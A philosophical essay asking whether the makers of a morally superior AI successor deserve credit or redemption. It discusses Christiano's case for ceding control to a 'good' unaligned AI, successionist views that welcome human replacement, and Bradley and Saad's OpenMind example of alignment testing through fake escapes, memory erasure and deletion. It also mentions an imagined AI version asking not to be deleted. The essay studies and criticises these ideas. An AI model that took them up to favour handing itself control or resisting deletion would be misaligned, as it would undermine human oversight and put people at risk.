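Descartes's principle about causes leads to much the same conclusion, but here the conclusion comes from overly generous praise. The exception is just as odd, since only bad people could create their own superiors. A bad person with c = −3, for example, would end up at −3 + 10 = 7, below the mind's 10.

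A defender could point out that a real successor would have many makers. If 200 engineers divided the credit equally, each would get 0.05 points and finish at 2.05. That removes the paradox, but also nearly all of the vindication. If instead giving one engineer credit leaves no less for the others, each could get nine tenths of the credit, and the paradox returns for all 200.

The problem gets worse if the laboratory runs many copies of its mind, as it plans to, because an engineer could then outscore the mind she helped build just by making more copies of it. If 1,000 copies are worth 10,000 points together, an engineer with a thousandth of the credit gets 10 points for them. Added to the 2 she already had, that gives her 12, while each copy has 10.

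The paradox arises because the formula adds up what a person has done, whereas "morally superior" compares two characters. However much people praise the engineer, her character remains worse than the mind's. A piano teacher with forty brilliant pupils may have done more for music than any of them and still be unable to play the concerto they can play. If we judge record and character separately, the engineer can have a magnificent record and still be a worse person than the mind.

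The formula also risks counting the same merit twice. The engineer's ten years of honesty and patience are part of her conduct, so they are already included in c. Anything that a × W(successor) adds must come from how the mind turned out, and much of that is luck. Kant would have set *a* at zero for this reason. Those who think that results matter can set it higher, but they must accept that the engineer's score can fall as well as rise. If the mind turns vicious after 500 years and its worth falls to −10, an engineer with half the credit drops from 7 to −3, although she died centuries earlier.

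### The chain of creators

The easiest way to give all of humanity a share of the credit is to drop the requirement that people meant to create a successor. But the credit then extends far beyond humanity, as another reconstruction shows.

1. Humanity deserves credit for the successor because it brought the successor about, whether or not most people meant to.
2. The ancestors of humans brought humans about without meaning to.
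3. So by the same rule those ancestors deserve credit for humans and, through them, for the successor.
4. The rule also applies to the ancestors' own ancestors, all the way back to the first microbes.

Suppose each link in this chain gets full credit for the worth of the next. Say modern humans' conduct is worth 2, early humans' conduct 1, and the conduct of everything before them 0, since a microbe does nothing right or wrong. If the mind is worth 10, modern humans get 2 + 10 = 12 and early humans get 1 + 12 = 13. Every earlier creature in the chain also gets 13, so the first microbes are worthier than the people who built the mind.

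Giving only half credit at each link reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Modern humans then get 7, early humans 4.5 and the ape before them 2.25. The ape has never done anything good or bad, yet it scores higher than modern humans do for all their own conduct.

Credit might fade faster over long distances, but the main reason to deny the microbes credit is that they planned nothing. The masons who laid the foundations of a medieval cathedral might have died a century before anyone finished the spire, and they would still deserve some credit for it, because they knew a spire was planned and dug deep enough to hold it.

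So causing the successor is not enough to earn credit for it. If credit also requires something like an intention to bring the successor about, most of humanity gets none, and neither do the microbes. Some people who died long ago may still deserve a little. A woman who campaigned against slavery in 1800 because she hoped that later generations would be fairer than her own was trying to pass on the fairness that the machine learned, even though she was not trying to build a machine.

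### Treating the successor as one would want to be treated

Makers might prove worthy by how they treat their successor, however much or little they contributed to its goodness. Hall discusses a "Meta-Golden Rule," which is to "treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge attributed the rule to I. J. Good, a mathematician who speculated early about superhuman machines, but Hall reports that nobody had been able to find it in Good's writings and suggests that Vinge may deserve the credit.

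The following is a reconstruction of how one might argue from this rule to the worth of the makers. Here, "the makers" means whoever controls the successor at the start.

1. People should treat those in their power as they would want anyone with similar power over them to behave.
2. For a while, makers have such power over their successor.
3. People would want their own creators, if they had any, to spare them needless suffering and let them run their own lives.
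4. So makers who do this for their successor act well, and at a time when the successor cannot force them to.
5. So they prove worthy by how they treat it.

Hall doubts that the rule is well founded. It seems to rest on Kant's idea that a moral principle must be universal, meaning that everybody could follow it, but Hall finds "universal" too vague to settle much. He asks, for example, whether he could propose a universal law that everyone should put redheaded white men first.

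Hall also applies a test from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which society people would choose if they did not know what place they would have in it. Hall points out that a world in which everyone has robot servants is less appealing if you might be one of the robots. By the same test, a human world with superior machines added, wise and sensitive "demigods", would be a better bet than the present one, because you might be a demigod, and if you were not, they would improve your life anyway. The only drawback Hall can think of is envy. But the test would support creating such beings and treating them well even if their makers were not admirable.

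Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published a related argument in 2018 about whether some unaligned AIs would still be good successors. He called an AI *aligned* if it tries to do what the people it works for want. He called an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction.

Christiano finds the golden rule very compelling. He wants to help people who can offer him little in return, largely because he would have wanted them to help him if their positions were reversed, and he has similar intuitions about aliens. He suggests that humans might be in roughly the same position with an unaligned AI as with aliens over whom they had all the power simply because humans got here first. A "good cosmic citizen" might then prefer to hand control to the AI rather than gamble on the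 alternative. He would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI were drawn from the same range of possible civilisations as humanity. But there are almost certainly differences, and he calls the situation very confusing.

He then offers an argument he calls "completely insane". Suppose people simulated the Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than theirs, then showed it the real world and gave it control. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect be exchanging homes. Mean civilisations would spoil the exchange by accepting a new home while keeping the old one, so the simulators would first test whether a civilisation was willing to do the same for others. Nice civilisations would then exchange homes, and mean ones would have to take their chances. If only one civilisation in ten accepted the deal, the simulators would need about ten attempts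 to find one that did. Christiano adds that people cannot be sure whether they are running such a test or taking it, and that if they are taking it, generosity might get them out of the simulation.

This comes close to the idea that makers prove their worth by how they treat a successor, but Christiano does not draw that conclusion. He is asking who should get control of the universe, not whether humans deserve praise. He strongly prefers building an aligned AI, because people could then keep thinking before doing anything irreversible, and he treats a good unaligned successor as a plan B. When he forced himself to guess, he said this plan might recover 25% of the value people would lose by building unaligned AI, but that more thought could move the figure down to nothing or above 90%.

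The simulation argument is hard to turn into a case for vindication, because makers who think they may be being tested have a reason to behave well whether or not they are good. A shopkeeper who gives the right change because any customer might be an inspector is prudent and may also be honest, but giving the right change does not prove his honesty. Christiano concedes that his argument depends on how accurately the simulators can judge intentions and on whether a civilisation could look nice and then defect. One reader of his post added that it would be a mistake to hand control to a civilisation that would pass it on to just anybody. By the same reasoning, makers who would yield to any mind at all are careless rather than generous.

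Even when the makers are sincere, the reconstructed argument is limited, because people may want far more from their creators than their creators owe them. A grown son may wish his parents would give him their house and move out, but they can keep it and still treat him well. So the golden rule gives makers a good reason to treat a successor decently, but a much weaker reason to leave it the planet.

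Christiano similarly distinguishes caring about an AI's welfare from being happy with whatever it chooses to do. He worries that compassionate people will go from the first to the second, especially if companies learn to make AIs seem sympathetic. He compares the result to an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe pursuing some strange version of profit while seeming more human than people do. A later essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, suggests that pessimism about such machines often comes from the stereotype of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Both points could be right, since a machine might have richer interests than paperclips and still be a poor ruler.

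Decent treatment may be hard to combine with caution. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) argues that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and creating a threat to humanity. Few people would want their own creators to rewrite their desires or switch them off whenever a test result looked odd. But makers who refused to do such things would be risking other people's lives, and those people could also appeal to the golden rule.

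Suppose the makers manage it anyway. Step 5 would then be true, but its truth would not depend on the successor being better than they are. A farmer who is kind to a dull old horse shows much the same virtue as an engineer who is kind to a brilliant mind. The laboratory's engineers would deserve just as much praise for treating the mind they built well if it had turned out to be only as honest as the average person.

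### What remains for evidence, addition and redemption

If people built a successor and yielded to it for moral reasons, that would be evidence that humans can put others first, at least when it matters most. But it would also weaken Dietrich's reason for replacing humans. Most of this evidence would be available before anyone switched the successor on. Alexander thinks making a successor people can be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one they can trust with the fate of humanity. If so, outsiders could learn a lot about the makers by watching whether they do that work.

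Addition holds up best against these arguments. The engineer who learned to care about cruelty became a better person through what she did, and she can take full credit for that without claiming any of the mind's goodness. She doesn't have to claim to be the mind's equal, so the paradox doesn't arise. The same is true of a humanity that bound itself on a good day, although only the people who helped bind it would have earned the credit.

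Redemption gets the least support. Under the formula, directors whose conduct is worth −3 would finish at −3 + 5 = 2 if they had half the credit for the mind. That positive total wouldn't show that they had redeemed themselves, because it would be the same whether or not they had repaid the woman who lost her house.

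## Whether the wish to build a superior successor comes from human failings

Suppose the woman who lost her house gets hold of a director's diary. In it he writes that patients bore him and most people are stupid, and that he paid for the mind because he wants to be remembered as the man who replaced them. (He does not say who will do the remembering.)

Nothing in the diary shows a fault in the mind, which still makes the mayor's daughter wait her turn. Rejecting the mind because of the diary would be an example of the *genetic fallacy*, judging a thing by its origin instead of its qualities. People can misjudge arguments in the same way. If Shiller turned out to hate his neighbours, his case for artificial replacement would be no weaker.

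But she would be right to think less of the director. He was seeking fame, so he can take little credit for the mind's kindness. He also cannot claim to have redeemed himself, because he was not trying to make amends to her or anyone else.

Until outsiders have better evidence about the mind, they can learn something from its maker's motives. A director who craves glory may launch early or ignore a bad test, so a diary revealing that craving would be a good reason to examine the mind again. If independent examiners then watched the mind work for ten years and found nothing wrong, the diary would hardly matter to patients.

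### Whose motives?

Critics who accuse makers of vanity or self-contempt mostly quote people who write about successors, but people who run AI companies often deny wanting one. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on 1 May that his company wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

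The Nation compares Altman's recent statement with his older ones. In 2017 he wrote that humans could either start up digital intelligence and fade away or find a way to merge with it, and he has signed up with a company that hopes to upload his brain after he dies. This history makes his recent statement look less candid. But a man who wants his own mind to last forever is not trying to give way to a better one, so any fault he has here is not self-contempt.

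If these executives' denials were sincere, the charge would not apply to them, but they would also lose credit for any morally better successor that emerged from their work. They would be in the same position as the engineer who only wanted better billing.

Even people who attend meetings about creating a successor to humanity may not want one. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens with Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, saying he wants AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish. He was speaking at an invitation-only symposium on creating a worthy successor.

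### Pride

The political scientist Charles Rubin has criticised the case for human replacement in The New Atlantis since 2003. In *The Rhetoric of Extinction*, Rubin (2006) reviewed four books about technological enhancement. He took their sales pitch to be that readers should drown any doubts about giving up human nature in "pride in leading the way to something better".

That phrase is Rubin's summary, not an admission by any of the writers he reviewed. The books were also mostly about improving human bodies and minds, for example with implants, so they are weak evidence about people who want to build a morally better machine.

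Moravec's own words are better evidence of pride. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit quotes him calling future machines "ourselves in more potent form". A father who saw his newborn son as a stronger version of himself would be admiring himself rather than his son. Still, Moravec's pride seems to be in the species rather than in himself, since he compares himself to a mosquito.

Pride is not always a fault. A piano teacher can rightly be proud of a pupil who plays better than she does. Her pride would become a fault if it made her keep him from a better teacher, or insist that he was ready for a concert when he wasn't. Likewise, an engineer's pride in the mind matters most when somebody finds a flaw in it, because pride could lead the engineer to dismiss the flaw.

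Some people who welcome a future without humans think their opponents are the vain ones. The philosopher Nick Land started accelerationism, a school of thought whose followers look forward to machines outgrowing human control. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) quotes the philosopher Vincent Lê, who says that accelerationism aims to "critique human narcissism" and asks why people still believe the universe revolves around them.

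This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks nothing could be better than a human being. But people can want to survive without thinking they are the centre of the universe, just as the residents of a fishing village can fight to save it without claiming it is the finest on the coast. The argument that people are not the centre of the universe applies equally to the software they build.

### Contempt

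The critic Adam Kirsch describes what he calls a "revolt against humanity" in *The People Cheering for Humanity's End* and in a short book. The rebels believe humanity's time in charge of the Earth is nearly over and that people should welcome this. They come from two camps that mostly want nothing to do with each other: environmentalists disgusted by what humans have done to nature, and transhumanists, who want technology to carry intelligence beyond the human body.

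The clearest contempt for humanity comes from the environmentalists, who are not trying to build anything. An essay on Kirsch's book in The New York Review of Books quotes the philosopher Patricia MacCormack, who calls humans "parasitic", wants everyone to stop having children, and regrets that no war or plague has wiped out the species. Her views are not evidence about the motives of people who want to create a better mind.

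Rubin finds a different sort of contempt among the transhumanists. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), he argues that Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil deeply resent the human body. He quotes Moravec's complaint that he has "very insistent drives" that take great effort to satisfy and are "never completely appeased". But people can resent their own appetites without despising other people. Plenty of monks have made the same complaint and still treated their neighbours kindly.

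Faggella has given his critics better material. Kulveit quotes a tweet in which Faggella says that "dumb apes forever" would be a "dumbass ending for earth life", and another remark about a mind as far above man "as man is above rodents". Someone who habitually talks about people as dumb apes can't fairly complain if others suspect him of contempt, even though people are ruder online than elsewhere and the tweet is about a future in which nothing better ever comes along, not about anyone now alive.

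Faggella replies to people who want humans to stay in charge that they are dreaming of an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom", which could not last. If that is true, giving up control is realistic and need not involve contempt. One of his defenders adds that the important question is what kind of process should shape the future, and that asking it does not assume that machines will replace people. A good test of such replies is whether they make a mistake that Kulveit says successionists often make. They defend the mild claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the kinds now likely are good. Faggella does better on this test than his tweets suggest, since he has also said that he would like AI progress to slow down.

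Kirsch sees more than contempt in the revolt. In a passage Rubin quotes in The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* (2023), Kirsch says that the rebels have "high ethical ambitions", such as compassion for suffering nature and love of knowledge, and that they call for drastic self-limitation. Rubin replies that transhumanists hardly practise self-denial, since Kurzweil promises immortality and unheard-of sexual pleasures.

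Each of them is right about some people. Kurzweil offers his readers a great deal, while Dietrich offers humans only a dignified exit. But people can only be generous with what is theirs, and someone who recommends that humanity end in two hundred years is mostly giving up the lives of other people's descendants. Rubin calls it irresponsible that Kirsch ends his book by hoping that "we" will not have the bad luck to be born into the last generation.

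In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) makes a harsher comparison, to eugenics. Twentieth-century eugenicists wanted some groups of humans to dominate the others. Torres uses "digital eugenics" for the wish to replace the whole species with digital minds, whether copies of human minds or entirely new ones.

The comparison is apt in that both the eugenicist and the digital eugenicist rank beings and use the ranking to decide who gets the future. But eugenicists ranked people against each other and had thousands of them sterilised, whereas Shiller rules out force and thinks that everyone's descendants should give way equally. A person can also believe that one being is better than another without despising the lesser one. Whether Faggella has contempt for lesser beings depends more on what he thinks he may do to a mouse than on how far above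 it he thinks he is.

Torres's evidence is mixed. The most damning evidence comes from Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, who told Vox that he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humans, and some who think it unethical to have human babies. If he is right, these people have worse faults than vanity. But he did not name them, so nobody can check what they meant. Torres also cites the AI blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligent minds that care about each other and have fun. The statement is shocking, but the trade is imaginary, and a person could make it while loving humans very much. It looks wrong because he would be making the trade for everybody else.

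Torres also accuses some successionists of hiding what they want. They say they oppose human extinction, but they count posthuman machines as part of "humanity", so our species could die out without anything they would call extinction. People who do this on purpose are deceiving the public, and that counts against them even if they feel warmly about humans. The accusation does not fit Dietrich or Shiller, who both say plainly that humans would be gone.

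### Salvation and self-justification

Some critics think that successionists want what religious people want. On the Vox podcast The Gray Area, Sigal Samuel discussed how successionism borrows old ideas about salvation and transcendence, and why AI is a dangerous thing to worship. The essay in The New York Review of Books similarly says that transhumanists seek redemption through technology instead of God. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) likens the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto, which repeats "we believe", to a creed, although he says there that he believes in "becoming fully human".

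A religious tone is poor evidence of a bad motive. Many abolitionists fought slavery because they thought God hated it, and few people think less of them for that. Religious hope becomes a problem for engineers when it makes them ignore evidence. Someone who is certain that an artificial mind will save the world may respond to a failed safety test by holding on to that belief instead of questioning whether the mind is safe.

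It is also odd for makers who need forgiveness to seek it from a mind they build. In most religions, the person who needs forgiveness does not design whoever grants it. A company that builds a mind in the hope of absolution shapes its own judge, so the mind's forgiveness would be weak evidence that the company deserved it.

Kulveit suggests that such a hope would appeal to people who build AI because it relieves an uncomfortable conflict. Most of them know the argument that humans may lose control of machines much cleverer than themselves, yet they are building the machines anyway, and they think of themselves as good people. Ideas that relieve this discomfort tend to spread whether or not they are true. Successionism does so by letting the builders see themselves as heroes on the right side of history. Kulveit says people more often use other excuses, such as that it is better if "the good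 guys" build the machines first.

The claim of vindication fits his description almost perfectly. An engineer who worries that she is helping to end humanity would be very glad to hear that she is redeeming it, so she should check the claim with more care than usual. But comforting beliefs are often true. A nurse may take comfort in believing that her work helps people, and she is nearly always right.

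Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest on the people closest to AI development. Researchers could test this by asking engineers for their views before they join an AI company and again a few years later. If many became successionists in between, that would give his theory some support. If they already held such views when they applied, the companies may just attract people who like the idea. He presents no such data. His theory also explains little about Dietrich and Shiller, who are philosophers and had built no dangerous machines to feel guilty about.

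One reader objected that Kulveit should answer his opponents' arguments before psychoanalysing them, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit partly agreed and said he had notes for an essay on the appeal of doom. The objection would be decisive if he were trying to refute successionism by explaining why people believe it, but he says at the start that he is not asking whether its claims are true. When the question is whether the builders deserve praise, it is reasonable to ask how they came to believe that they do.

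### Leaving the work to someone else

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher who has worked as an AI ethicist at Google, worries that people will stop trying to improve. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she compares today's AI systems to mirrors because they learn from records of what people have said and done. She thinks people have to keep working to become better than their past selves, and that a reflection of the past cannot do this work for them.

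*What’s driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), a reposted interview answer, suggests why people might want to give up that work. The speaker says that people are tired, lonely and unsure of the future, and have lost faith in one another. In the speaker's view, anti-humanism is a symptom of a sick society, though it is presented as enlightened. This is plausible for some people, but a lonely person's low opinion of others can still be correct. If loneliness and lost faith were the main cause, successionism should be rarer among people with close friends and decent local institutions, which would be interesting to test.

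People can certainly let a better mind decide as a way to dodge blame. A manager may follow a procedure he knows is foolish because nobody gets sacked for following procedure, and a minister who did whatever a laboratory's artificial mind advised would be just as safe.

But handing over a task is not always an evasion. A mother who cannot do algebra hires a tutor for her son because she takes his education seriously. If Dietrich were right that humans had improved about as much as they could, building a better mind would be the responsible thing to do. Kulveit thinks they have barely started. He argues that individuals could become much wiser, that humanity as a whole could improve even more, and that a wiser humanity could then decide whether to hand anything over.

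The drawback of his advice is that people and animals would go on suffering while humans worked on themselves. A defender of the project can say that it is better to start on the machine now and improve people as well. That is a good answer if the makers are doing both. Nobody at the laboratory needs an artificial mind to tell them to stop selling loans on terms that borrowers misread. If the directors were still selling such loans while they paid for a machine that would be fair on their behalf, Vallor's worry would apply to them.

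### Telling motives apart

Makers rarely leave diaries, so outsiders usually have to infer motives from what they do.

Humility and self-contempt can look alike, since a humble person and a self-hating one may both say that the artificial mind is better than they are. In a 1973 essay on servility, the philosopher Thomas Hill described a man he called the Self-Deprecator, who lets others take advantage of him because he thinks so little of his own achievements. Hill objected to the man's belief that he had to earn rights that everyone has, not to his low opinion of his achievements.

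Successionists can make the same mistake on behalf of a whole species. It is humble, and may be sensible, to think that a mind fairer than we are should settle our disputes. But to conclude that we therefore have no right to be here confuses merit with moral status. If the mind's makers met and moved from the first idea to the second without anyone objecting, they would be showing self-contempt.

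A maker's reaction to good news about humans is another way to tell humility from contempt. If surveys show that violence has fallen by half, a humble maker will be delighted and may wonder whether the project is as urgent as she thought, while a maker who despises humans will explain the surveys away.

What the makers would miss about human life can also help show whether they hold it in contempt. One opponent of successionism compares it to an offer to replace a forest with plastic plants that have more of whatever you say you like about real ones. A reader answered by describing a better forest made of living things, with trees as big as redwoods that had natural handholds, fireflies to light the paths, wolves that never attacked anybody and no mosquitoes. He added that he would not want it to replace every forest on Earth. His description makes it obvious that he loves forests, even though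 he may be wrong about ecology. A maker who could describe human life in such detail, and say what she wanted to keep, would be hard to accuse of contempt. Dietrich at least wants to keep art and science.

Outsiders can tell generosity from vanity by looking at how a team acts when helping to create the best successor would not bring it glory. If a rival laboratory had a kinder mind and were six months ahead, a generous team would be disappointed but would share its safety tests and perhaps close its own project, whereas a vain team would start raising serious doubts about the rival. The rival might really be careless, though. The team could show that its doubts were sincere by letting outsiders judge both minds and promising beforehand to accept the result.

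Vain people can imitate generosity when it costs them little. A company that gives a thousandth of its profits to a museum of human achievement has mainly bought publicity. Outsiders can learn more about whether the makers are generous from how they act when they have to give up something they want and when they do not expect anyone to find out.

### Mixed motives

Few people spend ten years on a project for a single reason. Suppose an engineer is building an artificial mind because she wants patients to be treated fairly and also wants to win a famous prize. For nine years, both wishes give her reason to do the same work. They conflict when she finds a fault in the mind, because reporting it will delay the launch and give the prize to someone else.

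If she reports the fault, her ambition has done no harm, and it would be petty to give her less credit because she would have enjoyed the prize. If she hides it, people will reasonably think less of the nine years as well, because she would apparently have abandoned the patients whenever they got in her way. If no fault ever turns up, nobody, perhaps not even she, will know which wish was stronger. She should still get some credit, because she wanted to help and did, but nobody should be very confident about how much.

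A bad motive takes away credit when it changes what the makers do, but its mere presence does not cancel a good motive. If the engineer also trained the mind to speak of her gratefully, her vanity would have spoiled part of the work, and no amount of concern for patients would make up for that.

Contempt is harder to excuse than ambition because it is directed at the people the maker is supposed to be helping. A rich man who throws coins at beggars because he likes to watch them scramble does feed them, but he deserves almost no credit for it. The director with the diary is in much the same position.

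### Parents, teachers and artists

If wanting to make something better than yourself is suspicious, then so are the wishes of many ordinary people. Parents hope their children will be kinder than they were, and good teachers want their pupils to surpass them.

Successionists often compare AI to children. Kulveit quotes Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, a method of training machines by reward, as saying "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled." People guide and teach children, who then "grow into their own beings", and Sutton thinks that "AI will be no different". His version is less vain than Moravec's because he expects the children to become themselves, not stronger versions of their parents.

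The comparison with parenthood does answer the charge that wanting a better successor must come from self-contempt. A mother who hopes her daughter will be more patient than she is need not hate herself. The comparison also shows that people can come to love something they made, even if they would not choose it over themselves in the abstract. One participant in these debates said that before accepting any successor, he would want to meet it and feel the joy he feels watching a child play and learn. That sounds much more like affection than disgust with humanity.

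But the comparison with children supports less than Sutton seems to want. When a couple have a baby, their neighbours can still have children, and as Kulveit says, most people want their own children to inherit the future. Parents also control small children a good deal, and the police intervene when grown children hurt people. If AI were really no different from children, its makers could keep it under fairly strict control for a long time.

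Other opponents of successionism appeal to loyalty. One says she would never agree to have her family sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and that this preference for her own kind is wired into her. A reader replied that he was wired to want to hurt people who oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. He is right that an innate preference can be bad. But most people who think carefully about these feelings want to keep their love for their families and are a little ashamed of their desire for revenge. A maker who doesn't feel this loyalty does not necessarily despise anyone, but he ought to understand that he is asking others to give up a loyalty he does not share.

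The charge of evasion is clearest in art. Nobody accuses a novelist of fleeing responsibility for inventing a character far gentler than himself. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, however, wrote *Emile*, one of the most influential books on raising children, after sending his own five to a foundling hospital. The book is no worse for that, and he deserves credit for it as a writer, but writing it did not make him a good father.

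Parents who want their children to vindicate them perhaps deserve the most suspicion. A man who failed his medical exams might push his daughter to become a surgeon so that his life will have been worth something. She may become a superb surgeon, and he may deserve some thanks for paying the fees, but he has used her to justify himself since she was six. Makers who built a better mind mainly to redeem themselves would be using it in the same way, and it would probably be perceptive enough to notice.

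## Whether a good successor could make up for wrongs done in creating it

Creators with the best motives can still wrong people. Suppose the laboratory's engineers care only about helping patients, but they cannot finish the mind without mistreating earlier versions of it and running risks that most people would refuse. They go ahead, and the mind is as good as they hoped. Someone who believes in redemption might say that its goodness makes up for what they did to create it.

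### Gauguin's gamble

Philosophers usually approach this kind of claim through an example from Bernard Williams. In his essay "Moral Luck" (reproduced by The Information Philosopher), Williams imagines a fictionalized Gauguin who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti. This Gauguin cares about his family and knows how badly they may fare without him, but he can't yet know whether he will be a great painter.

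Williams argues that only success can justify Gauguin's choice. If Gauguin becomes a great painter, he has a basis for thinking he was right to go, but if he turns out to lack the talent, he has none. No moral rule could have settled beforehand whether he should go. He couldn't apply a rule that excused great artists, because he doesn't yet know whether he is one, and a rule that excused anyone convinced of his own greatness would also excuse the deluded. Requiring the conviction to be reasonable is no better, because it is absurd to imagine Gauguin consulting professors of art before he leaves.

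Only some kinds of failure would prove the painter wrong to leave. If he paints for twenty years and the pictures are poor, he was wrong to go. If he injures himself on the voyage and never paints again, his family will have suffered for nothing, but he will never find out whether he could have painted good pictures. In the same way, a company learns whether it could have built a good mind if it builds a cruel one, but not if it loses its laboratory in an earthquake.

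Williams holds that Gauguin's success gives him no right to have his family accept his reasons, and that they can go on blaming him without making any mistake, even though a museum visitor can be glad he went to Tahiti. He compares the family to people whom a politician has cheated or injured for the sake of a good result. These victims may properly refuse to approve of what the politician did, even if the rest of us may properly approve of it, and it would be patronising to tell them that they are too closely involved to see the whole picture.

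If so, it is hard to see what the justification is worth. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, considers six readings of Williams and finds problems with all of them. On the most refined reading, success changes Gauguin's outlook. Painting has given his life meaning, and looking back, he no longer regrets his decision overall. Lang objects that an outlook can change for the worse. A man may stop regretting that he left his family because he has stopped caring about them. Lang also imagines a Gauguin who paints badly and then decides that the attempt was what mattered.

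Successful makers would be in much the same position. A director who lives comfortably in the world his gamble produced will find it hard to wish he hadn't taken it, and so will the artificial minds that exist because of it. Their gladness would be natural, but it would do little to show that the gamble was justified. A daughter can be glad to be alive even though her father hid his debts to persuade her mother to marry him, and her mother still has every right to be angry with him.

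### Risking other people's lives

The makers resemble the trustee in Williams's essay more closely than they resemble Gauguin. Williams says that a trustee for small children may not gamble with their money, even if all the winnings would go to them, and that winning would not even begin to remove the objection. The trustee could have placed the same bet with his own money. People who launch a mind powerful enough to endanger everyone are gambling with other people's lives, and they were never appointed to look after those lives.

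Suppose engineers think there is one chance in a thousand that the artificial mind they are about to launch will kill everybody. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is eight million. Even if nobody dies, the engineers may have something to make up for. A man would have a serious complaint if he learned that his neighbour had aimed a gun at him while he slept and pulled the trigger, with one chance in a thousand that it would fire. Bradley and Saad likewise assume that people can wrong someone by taking undue risks, even when no harm results.

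People expose one another to risk without asking. Every driver endangers pedestrians, and every aeroplane could crash into a house. Most people accept these risks because they are small, nearly everyone benefits from driving and flying, and voters can replace the governments that regulate both. A private launch of a new mind might meet none of these conditions.

The engineers could reply that delay kills people too. If ten million patients whom the mind would have cured died during another year of tests, waiting would cause more deaths than the eight million the engineers expect from launching. This is a serious argument, since surgeons may operate on an unconscious patient at far worse odds when the operation is the patient's best chance. But surgeons do this without consent only because they can't wake the patient and ask. The engineers could ask the public, and if they don't because they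 expect the answer to be no, they can hardly claim that everyone would have agreed.

The creators couldn't get everyone's consent, and requiring it would let a single objector block any risky project, including a power station. A fair vote, held after an honest account of the dangers, would be a reasonable substitute and would leave the losing side with a much weaker complaint. A good result cannot replace the vote. Someone who takes a neighbour's car without asking and returns it with a full tank still took it without asking, and only the neighbour can say whether she minds.

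### Childlessness and killing

Makers could also hand the world to a successor without killing anyone, if people chose to have no more children. Shiller argues for replacement on the ground that artificial lives could go better, but he says he isn't claiming that anyone should be barred from having children. A child who is never conceived has no complaint, because no such person exists. The last few generations might have one, since they would grow old as schools closed and towns emptied, even with artificial company. But if they had all freely chosen this, the makers would have little to make up for.

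However, letting people choose whether to have children would probably not end humanity. Suppose that 95% of people have no children, that the other 5% have three per couple, and that all their descendants also have three per couple. The first new generation would be only 7.5% as large as the present one, but each later generation would be 50% larger than the one before, and the eighth would be larger than the present one. Real families are less predictable, but a small group that wanted children could keep the species going indefinitely.

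Makers who promise to leave people free cannot also promise that humans will die out. If they insisted on extinction, they would eventually have to stop some families from having children. Forced sterilisation isn't murder, but it is a grave wrong, and its victims would live with it for decades. Makers might instead let land and food become so expensive that few people could afford to raise a family. They could then truthfully say that they had forbidden nothing, but this would be a weak defence.

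If the makers or the mind they created killed people instead, the victims could never receive an apology or compensation. If a gentler way would achieve the same result, the quality of the successor does not excuse killing.

### Emma and the versions before her

Makers can wrong the minds they create as well as people already alive. Bradley and Saad illustrate this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, which in 2080 sets out to emulate a human brain on a computer. It combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers into a single mind, Emma. At first her thinking is so disordered that she can hardly have beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis, and eventually she thinks as coherently as an ordinary adult.

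OpenMind then tries to make her values safe. It tricks her into thinking that she has escaped and watches what she does. If it dislikes the result, it erases her memory, adjusts her settings and tries again. It causes her stress or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. It also puts her through bereavement and betrayal to see whether her new values survive. Emma experiences about ten million years of this in just under two years of ordinary time.

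Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma, starting with the act of creating her. They don't think having children is generally wrong. But OpenMind creates Emma to use her, while loving parents care about a child for the child's own sake. It can foresee that it will harm her far more than a typical human life harms a person, and mostly not for her benefit. Parents can also say that raising a child is part of what makes their own lives worthwhile, but OpenMind is a company and has no life of its own.

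OpenMind might answer that Emma's life is good on balance and she would never have existed without the tests. It could even give her large amounts of pleasure to outweigh the suffering. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would bother, since most buyers prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that had happy lives. They also quote Schwitzgebel, who points out that he couldn't justify punching a colleague in the nose by saying he had once supported her pay rise.

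Bradley and Saad's last reply is the most damaging to a claim of redemption. OpenMind routinely deletes whole copies of Emma, many of which they regard as separate persons. Benefits to the Emma who reaches customers don't compensate the deleted ones, just as a thief doesn't repay his victim by giving a stranger a generous present. OpenMind can't easily plead self-defence either, because many of the deleted versions were too confused to threaten anyone, and OpenMind itself created whatever danger the others posed.

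The argument is weaker for the earliest versions. If they had no beliefs or desires, and perhaps no experiences, they may have lost nothing when OpenMind deleted them, so there could be far fewer victims than discarded versions. But a version that understands deletion and asks OpenMind not to delete it plainly has something to lose. Bradley and Saad offer Emma as an illustration, not a forecast, and they don't say that aligning such minds ethically is impossible.

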